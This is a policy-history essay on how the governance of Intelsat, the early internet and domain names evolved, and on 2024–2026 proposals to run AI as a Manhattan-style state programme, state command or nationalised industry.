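The annex gives 61.0, the only figure that makes its quotas add up to 100, so 60.1 probably has its last two digits reversed. The difference matters for ordinary decisions, because a 49.9 percent share would have let the other members outvote the United States. The United States would have kept its veto on the fourteen special matters with either figure, because the required vote was always set above the largest member's share.

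The special matters needed some European votes only at first, although Forethought also says that they always did. The requirement stayed at 12.5 while the founders' quotas shrank to make room for new members. Once new members from outside Europe held a combined quota of about 4.4 percent, they could reach 12.5 with Canada, Australia and Japan, without any European votes. Europe could therefore block these decisions only while Intelsat stayed small, and American policy was to make it global.

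The committee made most of its decisions unanimously, but the voting rules still mattered because Comsat knew in advance which proposals would fail.

### How the institution affected the choice of orbit

Engineers had two ways to cover the world with satellites. The leading idea in 1958, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spin Doctors*, was a fleet in low orbits, with ground stations switching from one satellite to the next as each crossed the sky. The other was to put satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where each circles at the same rate as the Earth rotates and so stays over the same place. Three of these can serve almost the whole planet.

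AT&T planned a fleet of satellites in medium orbits, which used better-developed technology. A call takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down, and AT&T had data suggesting that callers would not accept the delay. Jaffe described how NASA tested this on the internal telephone system of the Stanford Research Institute. The main problem was the mechanical switches that suppressed echoes, which were too slow, rather than the delay itself. Electronic switches worked much better, and a later trial across the Atlantic persuaded the FCC and AT&T that the delay was tolerable.

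According to Forethought, the government wanted geostationary satellites because their ground stations were simpler and cheaper, which suited both developing countries and armies in the field. AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poor countries because most international calls were between the United States and Europe.

The government was less united than this suggests. The Defense Department's own geostationary project, Advent, had problems with its design, rocket and costs, and had ended by 1962. Jaffe recalled that the department then began to doubt that the orbit was suitable for telephone calls. Comsat's founders raised enough capital for dozens of satellites in lower orbits. Even the 1964 agreement proposed geostationary satellites only for its first phase, which was both experimental and operational, and left the design of the later global system open.

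The Act took the decision away from AT&T. Whalen (2014) argues in *The Origins of Satellite Communications, 1945-1965* that in a free market AT&T would have launched its own low-orbit telephone system during the 1960s. Meanwhile, NASA had paid Hughes to build Syncom, a small geostationary satellite, and it worked in 1963. Comsat could compare the two designs without having invested in either. It turned down a joint offer of medium-orbit satellites from AT&T and the electronics company RCA, partly because of cost, and bought a satellite based on Syncom. That satellite, Early Bird, went into orbit on 6 April 1965.

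The institution therefore changed the technology mainly by changing who chose it. But without NASA's money and a successful test, a new owner would probably have chosen the same technology as AT&T.

The choice of geostationary orbit later weakened Intelsat. Jaffe pointed out that the idea of a single global system assumed a fleet of low satellites. Such a fleet passes over every country, so each region has little reason to launch its own. But a single geostationary satellite can serve one continent or one large country. A group of countries could therefore move part of its traffic off the global system at a fairly modest cost, if somebody would launch the satellite.

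### Renegotiation, rivals and privatisation

France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build a satellite called Symphonie outside Intelsat. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the project's directors asked NASA a year later to launch two of them. NASA refused because President Johnson's policy was not to launch any communications satellite outside the single global system. The two countries had no rocket of their own, so they could not yet launch the satellites.

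The refusal came shortly before talks on permanent arrangements, which the 1964 agreement required. The talks began in February 1969 and lasted more than two years. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise that became the basis of the final text. The new agreements took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned.

The agreements ended the United States' majority by capping its votes at 40 percent, however much it used the system, and required Comsat to hand over management by 1979. Each government had one vote in a new assembly, while a board with seats based on investment supervised the daily work. The agreements still referred to a single global system but included a procedure for starting separate ones. In 1974 an American rocket launched Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite.

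The Soviet Union proposed its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1968 and founded it in 1971. Intersputnik's agreement emphasises the sovereignty and independence of states, whereas one country had started with 61 percent of the votes in Intelsat. Forethought counts Intersputnik's small size among the signs of Intelsat's success, but notes that most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic, so Moscow had little need for a large international system. The two camps were not entirely separate, and Evans and Lundgren, in *No Heavenly Bodies*, trace satellite links that crossed the Iron Curtain.

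Intelsat lost far more business to its own members. Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972 and the United States in 1974, and western Europe's regional organisation, Eutelsat, launched its first in 1983. A year later President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat on international routes.

Whalen reports that Early Bird offered almost ten times the capacity of the undersea telephone cables at about a tenth of the price. Satellites kept this advantage until 1988, when the first fibre-optic cable crossed the Atlantic. Competition from cables forced Intelsat to lower its prices on busy routes, and because its rules prohibited price discrimination, it had to lower them in developing countries too. This helped poor countries but left less money from the profitable routes to pay for other routes.

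Rich members lost interest in the arrangement, and with the Cold War over, the United States no longer wanted to impress the developing world. In 1998 Intelsat transferred five satellites to a new Dutch company that would compete with it, and in 2001 Intelsat itself became a private company. Notes to the US Code, reproduced by CustomsMobile, show that parts of the 1962 Act lapsed on 17 March 2000 under the American law behind this change, although Forethought dates that law to 2001. In its report to Congress on the bill, the Senate committee argued that Comsat's special ownership rules now hindered competition. Congress had written many of those rules to prevent a monopoly.

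| Question | Comsat, from 1963 | Intelsat, 1964–73 | Intelsat, 1973–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Carriers and the public | Comsat and foreign carriers or governments, by quota | The members, by investment |
| Who pays? | Shareholders, then customers | The members, then customers | The members, then customers |
| Who decides? | Fifteen directors, three of them presidential appointees | A committee with weighted votes, through Comsat | An assembly of governments and a board based on investment |
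| Who checks the deciders? | The FCC and other federal agencies | The investors on the committee | Member governments |
| Who may know how it works? | The company, and federal agencies in part | The members, for use in the system but not for rockets | The members |
| Who gets the benefits? | Shareholders and telephone users | Members as investors and users, and American diplomacy | Members as investors and users |

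### What American dominance made easy

Forethought treats Intelsat as proof that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together, and proposes it as a model for AGI. But Intelsat's conditions were unusually favourable. The United States was the only member that could launch a communications satellite, and Comsat had ordered Early Bird before anyone signed the Intelsat agreements. Intelsat had almost no competitors for more than a decade, partly because it worked well and partly because the United States refused to launch any.

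But the United States could not do everything alone, because a satellite link needs a ground station at each end, and foreign governments controlled the land and the telephone networks. When Early Bird went up, stations already existed in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Brazil and Japan. Jaffe thought Intelsat would have needed several more years to get started without them. Most of this groundwork came from earlier experiments that NASA and AT&T had arranged with individual countries.

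Intelsat's own achievement is clearer from who received the service. Its satellites covered the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans by July 1969, just before the first Moon landing, and it eventually had more members than the United Nations. The historian Hugh Slotten, in an abstract for the American Historical Association (2009), contrasts this network with the older international one, which rested on AT&T's commercial dominance. The new network gave global needs the same rank as American economic and political interests. AT&T would probably have connected New York and London by satellite without Intelsat, but it had much less reason to connect Nairobi.

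The renegotiation is also hard to explain by American dominance alone. The interim agreement had no expiry date and remained in force until its replacement took effect, and American negotiators wanted to prolong it. Europe did not have its own working launcher until 1979, so the United States could have held out for several more years. It accepted the loss of its majority in 1971 because it had promised in 1964 that every member would have a say in general policy.

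## The internet, from defence project to commercial service

The United States planned Intelsat as a commercial network from the start, but the internet became one in stages. It began in 1969 as a Defense Department research project. In the 1980s the National Science Foundation built a faster network for universities, and in 1995 it left long-distance traffic to private companies.

### A defence research network

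The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded computer science for the Defense Department. Computers were very expensive, so ARPA wanted its research groups to use one another's machines instead of each asking for a new one. Its network, ARPANET, linked four sites in California and Utah by the end of 1969. A small computer at each site split outgoing messages into packets, sent them over telephone lines leased from AT&T, and reassembled the messages that arrived.

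Frazer's *NSFNET*, the final report on the later science network, describes packet switching on ARPANET as a way to keep communications working during a nuclear attack. The report probably confuses two projects. Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation had proposed a packet network for that purpose in the early 1960s, but Charles Herzfeld, ARPA's director when the agency approved ARPANET, later denied that ARPANET was meant to survive a nuclear war.

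The Defense Department owned ARPANET's switching computers and paid for the network, and normally only organisations working for ARPA or another government agency could connect. University researchers wrote most of the technical rules and circulated their proposals freely. In *Inventing the Internet* (1999), the historian Janet Abbate argues that the design favoured military values such as survivability and flexibility over low cost and ease of use, but also reflected the academics' preference for decentralised authority and open exchange. ARPANET therefore had the military ownership and funding that the weapon framing suggests, but not the secrecy.

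In the early 1970s ARPA offered to hand the network to AT&T, which declined. If AT&T had accepted, the network might have become part of a regulated telephone monopoly.

By the early 1980s the armed forces relied on ARPANET for daily business, and the defence agency that ran it worried about intruders reaching military computers through universities. In 1983 the Defense Department moved 68 of the network's 113 nodes to a separate network, MILNET. The two networks could still exchange email because ARPANET had switched that January to TCP/IP, a set of rules that lets networks with different owners pass packets to one another. Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn had begun to design TCP/IP for ARPA ten years earlier.

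As with atomic energy in 1954, the military kept its own part of the technology and the rest became easier to reframe. But Congress had to pass a law to let companies own reactors, whereas the Defense Department split its network by administrative decision.

### A facility for science

Most academics still had no access. Frazer reports an estimate that only about half of the large American research universities had an ARPANET connection, and often just one department used it. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, had paid for five supercomputer centres and needed a way for scientists elsewhere to use them. In 1986 it linked the centres and an atmospheric research laboratory with a network called NSFNET. The lines carried 56,000 bits a second and were overloaded within a year.

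In November 1987 the NSF chose Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, to build a replacement with the computer maker IBM and the telephone company MCI. The NSF used a cooperative agreement, which let its officials attend the partners' meetings and approve changes by telephone. Under a contract, it would have been buying a specified service for the government, and under a grant it could have done little to guide the project.

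The new backbone, the long-distance part of the network, opened in July 1988 with 13 sites and lines about 27 times as fast as the old ones. Universities connected to it through regional networks. The National Academies' *Realizing the Information Future* (1994) counts more than a dozen regional networks that started in 1986 and 1987, when the NSF was expanding its grants. Stephen Wolff, who ran the programme, thought it lucky that the NSF had chosen to build only the backbone and let the regional networks connect everybody else.

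The NSF spent $57.9 million on the backbone over seven and a half years, and the state of Michigan added $5 million. How much IBM and MCI gave is disputed. *Management of NSF Network* (Habermann, Hood and colleagues, 1992), the record of a congressional hearing in March 1992, includes testimony from both sides. Douglas Van Houweling of Merit testified that Merit and its partners matched every NSF dollar with more than four of their own. William Schrader, who ran a competitor, Performance Systems International, said the NSF's gain was only a factor of two, and that even this figure was inflated. He claimed that IBM had valued its equipment at about $100,000 a site when commercial equipment would have cost $25,000. Both men had a business interest in their figures.

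### How the ban on commercial traffic gave way

The NSF's legal authority covered science and education, so the agency limited what the backbone could carry. The draft policy in force from 1988 required all traffic to support "scientific research and other scholarly activities", according to a workshop report quoted in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*. The NSFNET policy of July 1990 widened this to research and education in and among academic institutions. In February 1992 the NSF announced a version that also covered the research arms of companies, provided that they were doing open scholarly work. The June 1992 version kept that clause and still prohibited other for-profit activities.

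The limit was hard to enforce and awkward to obey. Mitchell Kapor, who chaired a trade association of commercial networks, told the 1992 hearing that people could do business by electronic mail with impunity because nobody else could read it. He said honest companies stayed away because they could not tell what the policy allowed. Ellen Hoffman of Merit described a different problem for regional networks, using the example of the Ford Motor Company wanting to join a Michigan network with 30 universities. The example raised the question of whether somebody would have to build a second network for Ford if its traffic was not educational.

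The backbone also needed more money. Traffic was doubling every seven months, and the partners wanted lines that carried 45 million bits a second, which nobody had yet used for a network of this kind. In September 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI set up a non-profit company, Advanced Network & Services (ANS), to run the backbone as Merit's subcontractor. ANS could sell spare capacity to businesses, whose payments were meant to help fund the scientists' network, and the following May it created a for-profit subsidiary to handle those sales.

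Schrader objected that this had privatised a public facility in secret. The NSF had been paying a contractor to run the agency's own network, but for the faster lines it bought a share of a network that ANS owned. Only ANS could carry commercial traffic across the backbone to the regional networks, and the agreements granting this right did not become public until December 1991. Van Houweling chaired the boards of both Merit and ANS. Schrader's company was losing business to ANS, so he had good reason to make the arrangement sound sinister, but Kapor described the same exclusive right in milder language. The NSF's inspector general later criticised the agency for approving the change without the usual internal reviews.

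Even with its exclusive right, ANS could not simply open the network to commerce. It first connected Dialog, a large seller of online information, for commercial traffic only. The regional networks had to sign a complicated agreement to receive such traffic, and few did. According to Schrader, Dialog found that it could reach fewer than 5 percent of internet users, so it agreed to follow the research policy instead.

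Meanwhile, other companies bypassed the backbone. In 1991 several commercial networks, including Schrader's, formed the Commercial Internet Exchange, whose members exchanged traffic without limits on its content. By the time of the hearing, a customer could reach more than 3,000 firms through the exchange.

### What Congress changed, and what replaced the backbone

The witnesses in 1992 described the network differently. Eric Hood, who spoke for the regional networks, said the policy was like requiring two telephones on every desk, one for educational calls and one for commercial calls. Kapor compared internet connections to air freight and overnight mail, which customers buy from whichever company they like. Michael Roberts, speaking for a group of 48 universities, replied that the NSF's next agreement would not be for standard telecommunications services. He wanted a partnership to keep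 a research network at the frontier.

Each comparison suited the organisation that made it. The regional networks wanted business customers, Kapor's members wanted to sell connections, and the universities wanted the government to keep supporting their network. This fits the rival explanation that parties choose a framing to match their interests. But Congress had begun to see the network as infrastructure before this dispute reached it. The High-Performance Computing Act of 1991 mentions a programme that could "improve the national information infrastructure for use by all Americans", and according to Kapor it also set the goal of moving the research network into commercial operation once private networks could meet researchers' needs.

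The legal obstacle was the NSF's founding statute. Wolff told the hearing that the foundation's lawyers considered its current policy as liberal as the statute allowed. In October Congress removed the obstacle with one sentence in the Scientific and Advanced-Technology Act of 1992, a law mainly about training technicians at two-year colleges. The NSF could now support researchers' access to networks that were also used substantially for other purposes, if those uses tended to improve the networks for research and education. The amendment did not mention NSFNET, order the foundation to drop its policy or require a sale.

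No single date marks the opening of the network to business. The NSF's website gave March 1991, which the June 1992 policy contradicts. Asked about this years later, Curran (2015) replied in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic* that significant changes came in both years.

The NSF had already decided that it did not want to run a general network indefinitely. Wolff compared NSFNET to the university computing centres that the foundation had once paid for and then left to the market. A draft of the new plan drew more than 240 pages of public comments. Under the final version, the regional networks received grants to buy service from commercial providers, and the grants shrank to nothing over four years. To get this business, a provider had to connect to exchange points that telephone companies managed in or near New York, Washington, Chicago and San Francisco. This requirement kept the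 private networks connected to one another. The NSF also paid MCI to run a very fast network only for research.

On 30 April 1995 the NSF shut down the backbone, which by then linked more than 50,000 networks in 93 countries. The government had little to sell, because MCI had supplied the circuits from the beginning and ANS already owned the newer backbone. It changed how the internet was run mostly by ceasing to be a customer. It could not have withdrawn from atomic energy as easily, because it owned the plants and the fuel.

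### Standards and names

Companies owned the lines after 1995, but not the technical standards. These come mainly from the Internet Engineering Task Force, founded in 1986, which anyone may join as an individual. Its working groups seek what they call rough consensus instead of holding formal votes. It publishes its standards free of charge, and companies choose whether to use them.

Firms can still influence the process through the people they employ. Frazer writes that engineers from IBM and the equipment maker Cisco used a napkin outside one of the task force's meetings to sketch the rules by which large networks exchange routing information. Merit then tested the rules and used them on the backbone. In 1992 Schrader complained that the head of the task force had kept that position after ANS hired him as a vice-president. But ANS could not stop a rival from using a published standard,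 so influence over the process was less valuable than ownership would have been.

Names were harder to share, because two organisations cannot both use the same one. The domain name system translates names such as "example.org" into the numbers that computers use. Someone has to decide what goes into the root zone, a small file at the top of the system that lists endings such as ".org" and ".uk" and the computers responsible for each.

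A research institute had long kept the main registry under a defence contract. In 1992, Wolff reported, the Defense Department was paying a new contractor to serve only the department's own network, so the NSF paid the same firm month by month to register everybody else. Commercial users were already the firm's largest group of customers. The NSF then gave the civilian work to Network Solutions, and from 1995 let it charge for names. This made registration profitable and led to complaints about a private monopoly.

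In 1998 the Clinton administration recognised a new non-profit corporation in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), to coordinate the system. The Commerce Department kept a contract with ICANN and checked changes to the root zone before they took effect. Other governments disliked this American role, and some, including Russia and China, wanted to give more authority to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

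The department announced in 2014 that it would hand over its role, but only to an arrangement not led by any government or group of governments. Officials clearly knew of the intergovernmental option and rejected it, so they had not overlooked it as a result of the infrastructure framing. Engineers, companies, civil society groups and governments then spent two years developing a replacement. Under the new rules, representatives of these groups can remove ICANN's directors. Four American states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

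### A dispute over two legal categories

When the network was left to private companies, their duties to customers remained unsettled. The 1934 Communications Act had made telephone companies common carriers, which must carry anyone's traffic on equal terms. A 1996 amendment applied these duties to "telecommunications services", which transmit what the customer chooses, but not to "information services", which let customers store, process or retrieve information.

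Internet access can look like an information service or a telecommunications service, depending on which part seems important. In 2002 the FCC classified access over cable television lines as an information service, and in 2005 the Supreme Court accepted this by six votes to three because the wording of the law was ambiguous. The majority compared internet access to a car, reasoning that a dealer offers the car rather than the engine inside it. Justice Scalia, in dissent, argued that a pizzeria that brings pizza to the door does offer delivery, even if nobody orders delivery without the pizza.

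The label soon limited what the FCC could do. In 2010 it prohibited providers from blocking lawful websites or discriminating unreasonably between them, while still classifying internet access as an information service. A federal appeals court struck down these rules in 2014 because they imposed a common carrier's duties on companies that the FCC had said were not common carriers. In 2015 the commission therefore reclassified internet access as a telecommunications service and banned providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for priority. It declined to regulate prices as commissions do for electricity. The same court upheld the 2015 rule in 2016.

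The FCC reversed itself in 2017 and again in April 2024. The votes in 2015, 2017 and 2024 were all three to two, with Democratic commissioners for common-carrier status and Republicans against it. Two months after the 2024 vote, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that judges must interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency. On 2 January 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit set aside the 2024 rule. The court held that internet providers offer an information service because they give customers the ability to retrieve information stored elsewhere.

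The commission's membership changed much more between these votes than the technology did, so the framing looks like an argument for policies that each side already preferred. But the categories also limited what the commission could do. In 2010 the FCC wanted to require equal treatment without applying the rest of utility law, and the 2014 decision meant it could not do so under the label it had chosen. Since 2025, a new majority that wanted to restore the 2015 rule would probably need Congress to change the statute. States can still set some rules, and California has had a law against blocking and paid priority since 2018.

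### What each institution passed on

| Question | ARPANET, 1969–83 | NSFNET backbone, 1988–95 | Commercial networks, from 1995 | Domain name system, from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | The Defense Department, with leased lines | Public and private partners, then ANS | Private companies, for the most part | Nobody owns the whole; ICANN coordinates it |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, through the defence budget | Taxpayers, IBM and MCI | Investors and customers | People and firms that register names |
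| Who decides? | ARPA, and later the defence agency that ran it | The NSF and Merit | Each company, for its own network | ICANN's board, with advice from users and governments |
| Who checks the deciders? | The Defense Department and Congress | The NSF's inspector general and Congress | Regulators and competitors, in part | The groups that can remove the board |
| Who may know how it works? | Anyone who reads the technical papers | Anyone who reads the technical papers | Anyone, for the shared standards | Anyone, for most of it |
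| Who gets the benefits? | Defence researchers, then the armed forces | Universities, then some companies | Customers and shareholders | Internet users, and firms that sell names |

NSFNET took its working communication rules, TCP/IP, from ARPANET. The NSF required TCP/IP partly because no company owned it and partly because ARPANET already used it. Wolff credited this requirement with creating an industry, and said that a switch had cost $120,000 before NSFNET and a much faster successor now cost under $10,000. The commercial internet inherited regional networks, trained engineers and millions of users from NSFNET. Some founders of the regional networks became NSFNET's competitors, including Schrader, who had helped start one in New York.

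The later owners also inherited weaknesses. ARPANET's designers wrote rules for a small community whose members mostly trusted one another, and the NSF's first aim was to connect as many campuses as possible. In November 1988 a graduate student's program spread between computers and disabled thousands of them. ARPA responded by funding an emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University, but the basic rules stayed the same. In his 1992 testimony Hood listed security, authentication and privacy among the hard problems researchers had yet to solve, and also asked Congress to let commercial traffic onto the network.

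The routing rules from the napkin show how such a gap could last. A network announces which addresses it can reach, and its neighbours originally had no built-in way to check the claim. In 2008 Pakistan's main telephone company tried to block YouTube inside the country by making a false announcement, which spread and made the site unreachable in much of the world for about two hours. This is fair evidence that security suffered because a trusting research community designed the network before strangers and businesses arrived.

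The order of the framings only partly explains the early internet's weak security. The military came first and, as an institution that thought in terms of enemies, should have insisted on security. It had the encryption to provide it, but the secrecy that the weapon framing favours kept that encryption from the people building the public network. Cerf has recalled working with the National Security Agency in the 1970s on a secure version of the network, but the encryption was classified and he could not share it with his university colleagues. The United States continued to treat most strong encryption as a munition for export purposes until 1996.

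The internet's commercial owners have had three decades to fix the flaws they inherited, but they have little incentive to do so. A provider that publishes signed records of its own addresses mainly protects others from false announcements, and only if other networks check the records. The signing system has been available since about 2011, but it covered only half of the internet's routes by 2024.

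The argument that neglect was inherited from the research network is weaker for liability. Congress settled reactor owners' liability in 1957, before the industry had grown, but made no similar arrangement for harm caused by insecure networks. A science agency connecting universities had little reason to ask for one. However, software companies also disclaimed responsibility for defects in programs that had no connection to a research network. The best-known protection for internet companies also came after commercialisation. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, a commercial online service, could be liable for a customer's defamatory message because it moderated its message boards. Congress responded in February 1996, nine months after the backbone closed, with a law now known as Section 230, which generally prevents online services from being treated as the publishers of what their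 users write. Legislators had companies like Prodigy in mind.

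## Proposals to treat AI as a weapons programme

The internet began in the Defense Department and ended up with private companies. Several proposals made since 2024 would move AI the other way, towards the state, and their supporters often compare them to the Manhattan Project.

People use that comparison for three different plans. In a state programme, the government would build AI systems itself in its own data centres, though it could hire contractors to run them, as it did at Hanford. Under state command, or soft nationalisation, private companies would go on building AI with their own money, but the government could tell them what to supply, to whom, and how to guard it. It would get this control through contracts, equity stakes, security rules or emergency powers, without fully owning the companies. Full nationalisation would transfer the companies to the state.

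| Question | State programme | State command | Nationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | The federal government | The companies' shareholders | The federal government, after a takeover |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Investors and customers, plus government contracts | Taxpayers, then taxpayers and customers |
| Who decides? | Officials and the president | Company managers, within government orders | Officials, or managers they appoint |
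| Who checks the deciders? | Congress, mainly members with clearance | Congress, and courts when a company sues | Congress and the courts |
| Who may know how it works? | People with clearance | The companies and some officials | Whoever the government allows |
| Who gets the benefits? | The United States, as military advantage | Shareholders, customers and the armed forces | The public or the armed forces, depending on the purpose |

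### A recommendation to Congress and the Genesis Mission

The best-known official proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on trade and security relations with China. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. The twelve commissioners listed this first among their ten key recommendations.

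They asked Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to have the secretary of defense give AI equipment a "DX" rating. Under the American rules on defence production, suppliers must fill DX orders before all others, including defence orders with a lower rating. If a chip maker had promised 10,000 processors to a cloud company, a DX order for 8,000 would leave that company with 2,000 until the factory made more.

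Neither request would create a government laboratory. The companies would keep their data centres and presumably their models, so the proposal is closer to state command than to the Manhattan Project, after which it is named. The recommendation does not settle who would own an AGI system built this way or who would decide how to use it. These questions did not arise with the atomic bomb because it belonged to the government from the start.

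All twelve commissioners approved the report, but they were voting on 32 recommendations, on subjects as different as customs duties and biotechnology, so the vote is weak evidence that they had all examined this one closely. Congress had also set up the commission to study the security implications of trade with China, so it was always likely to see AI as part of a contest.

Comparisons between AI and the Manhattan Project became more common under President Trump. Rebecca Gibbons, a nuclear policy scholar who criticises the comparison, notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post from his department declaring that "AI is the next Manhattan Project". The department has an interest in the comparison because it still owns the weapons laboratories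 and would be the obvious agency to run a second Manhattan Project.

In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, a national programme for using AI in science. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes the effort as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

Its structure is mostly scientific. The president's science adviser provides general leadership, and the energy secretary runs the programme. The secretary must combine supercomputers and federal scientific data in one platform, then use it to train scientific models and automate experiments. He had 60 days to list at least 20 research challenges in fields such as biotechnology, fusion and critical materials. The Department of Energy (2025) said the mission would double the productivity and impact of American science and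 engineering within a decade. The order gives the Defense Department no role of its own and does not mention AGI. It also asks the science adviser to look for opportunities to work with other countries.

The weapon framing is more visible in the rules on access, which require the secretary to vet users and apply classification and export controls. But such rules are normal at laboratories that also design nuclear weapons, so they may reflect the department's other work more than any view of AI.

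Companies join the mission by agreement, and the order gives the secretary no power to command a frontier developer. The order provides no new money, and the work depends on what Congress appropriates. The secretary reports once a year to the president, through the science adviser and the budget director. The order requires no report to Congress, whereas the 1946 Act required the AEC to keep a congressional committee fully informed.

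The comparison with the Manhattan Project did little to shape the Genesis Mission. It seems to have served mainly to convey how ambitious the mission was.

### Orders to a private company

The US government came closer to commanding an AI developer in early 2026. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supplied its Claude models to the Defense Department but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. It threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract, label the company a risk to the military supply chain, and invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put defence contracts first.

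Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to the armed forces and the other as essential to them. It was also unclear whether the Act allowed what the department wanted. The government usually uses it to move an order up the queue, as a DX rating does, but here the department wanted to change the terms on which a company sold its product, and perhaps the product too.

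Anthropic refused and lost the contract. The department did not invoke the Act but did apply the supply-chain label, an action courts have called unlawful, according to Gibbons's article in War on the Rocks.

Anthropic was privately owned throughout the dispute, and its investors and customers paid for most of its work. The company's refusal was the first check on the department, and the courts were the second. A government laboratory could not have refused or sued. Whether that counts in favour of private ownership depends on who ought to set limits on surveillance and weapons. In a democracy that is normally the legislature's job, but Congress had not set the limits that the company and the department were fighting over.

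In March 2026, after OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the department, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it might have been better if building AGI were a government project. He did not think this likely.

Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had warmed to government because they wanted to shift their legal liabilities, for example over copyright, and protect their finances from competition by models that anyone can download. He predicted that many of his clients would sue the two companies unless they were nationalised first. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026), which reports his remarks, notes that neither Altman nor Amodei had called for nationalisation in that month's debate.

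Karp is not a neutral source, because he sells software to the same government. But the motive he describes has a precedent in the 1950s, when companies hesitated to build nuclear reactors until Congress limited their liability for accidents.

### Taking over the companies

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to nationalise AI companies to take power away from their owners. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (30 October 2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". He complains that outsiders cannot see into the laboratories, so they cannot tell whether the companies are building an "extinction machine" or committing fraud.

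Some readers of Ackerman's column thought he was proposing a bailout, and one told him that France had paid owners huge sums when it nationalised industries in the 1980s. Three days after the column, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners of AI companies should get nothing, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies over.

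American law makes nationalisation very difficult. The Defense Production Act once let the president requisition property, but that power expired in 1953. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Nationalisation would therefore probably need a new law and, for the largest companies, hundreds of billions of dollars. Congress had to authorise even the 1918 takeover of the telephone system, which left AT&T with its owners.

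Even with a lawful takeover, the government might still not get much of what makes AI companies valuable. It would get the models and the research code, but the companies rent many of their computers from cloud firms, and their researchers can resign. Burleson had an easier task in 1918 because the telephone wires were fixed in place.

In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argued against state ownership of AI companies. He was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders's milder proposal for a public stake in them. According to Asianet Newsable's *Sacks Slams Sanders' AI Plan, Warns of 'CCP-Style Social Credit'*, Sacks warned that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of corporations and government, and that the government could use AI for censorship and surveillance.

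Ackerman shares part of this fear, since he objects to AI becoming embedded in the "Security State". But his remedy would give AI to the government that runs the security agencies, which would make the problem worse unless new laws also restrained those agencies.

### The case for state control

The strongest argument for treating AI as a weapon is probably the risk of theft. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. The thief then needs only enough computers to run it, whereas a spy who stole the design of an atomic bomb still needed a country with plants like those at Hanford and Oak Ridge.

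The likely thieves include foreign intelligence services. A government has tools against them that companies mostly lack, such as security clearances, counter-intelligence officers and guarded sites. These tools can fail, as they did when Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project.

Gibbons criticises the nuclear comparison but explains the second argument, public control, well. The head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others may use to harm millions of people. An American president has even greater power over nuclear weapons, but voters choose the president, Congress can remove him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order to launch. AI executives, by contrast, answer to investors. She concludes that the country needs oversight and rules for every company. This falls far short of state ownership, and a regulator could provide it without anyone calling AI a weapon.

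The third argument is that the United States must stay ahead of its rivals. If the first country to build AGI gained a decisive advantage, a delay of a few months could matter a great deal. A government could pool the chips and researchers that several companies now use for similar work in one project. But pooling them would also end the competition that has helped those companies move fast. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, observes that AI's main developers, intellectual property and investment are private, unlike those of the Manhattan Project, and that companies are mobilising huge resources to win market share.

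A lack of in-house expertise would also slow a government down. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the government that started the bomb project understood the science behind it. A new AI agency would have to hire most of its experts from the companies it wanted to replace.

### The fear of a rival

Gibbons begins a discussion of the Manhattan Project with Albert Einstein, who came to regard his 1939 letter warning Roosevelt about Germany as his biggest regret. In June 1942, Hitler decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb because his advisers expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). The US Army took over the American project that same summer.

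Roosevelt could not have known how far Germany was from building a bomb, and it was reasonable for him to assume the worst. But in November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and the Manhattan Project continued. By then the United States was also fighting Japan, and tens of thousands of people worked in the project's plants. A government that starts a weapons programme because of a rival may find it hard to stop after learning that the rival is not close to having the weapon.

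In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, an American crash programme could start the race it was meant to win. Their judgement doesn't settle the matter, because China could be close behind without racing, and a secret Chinese decision to race might take years to discover.

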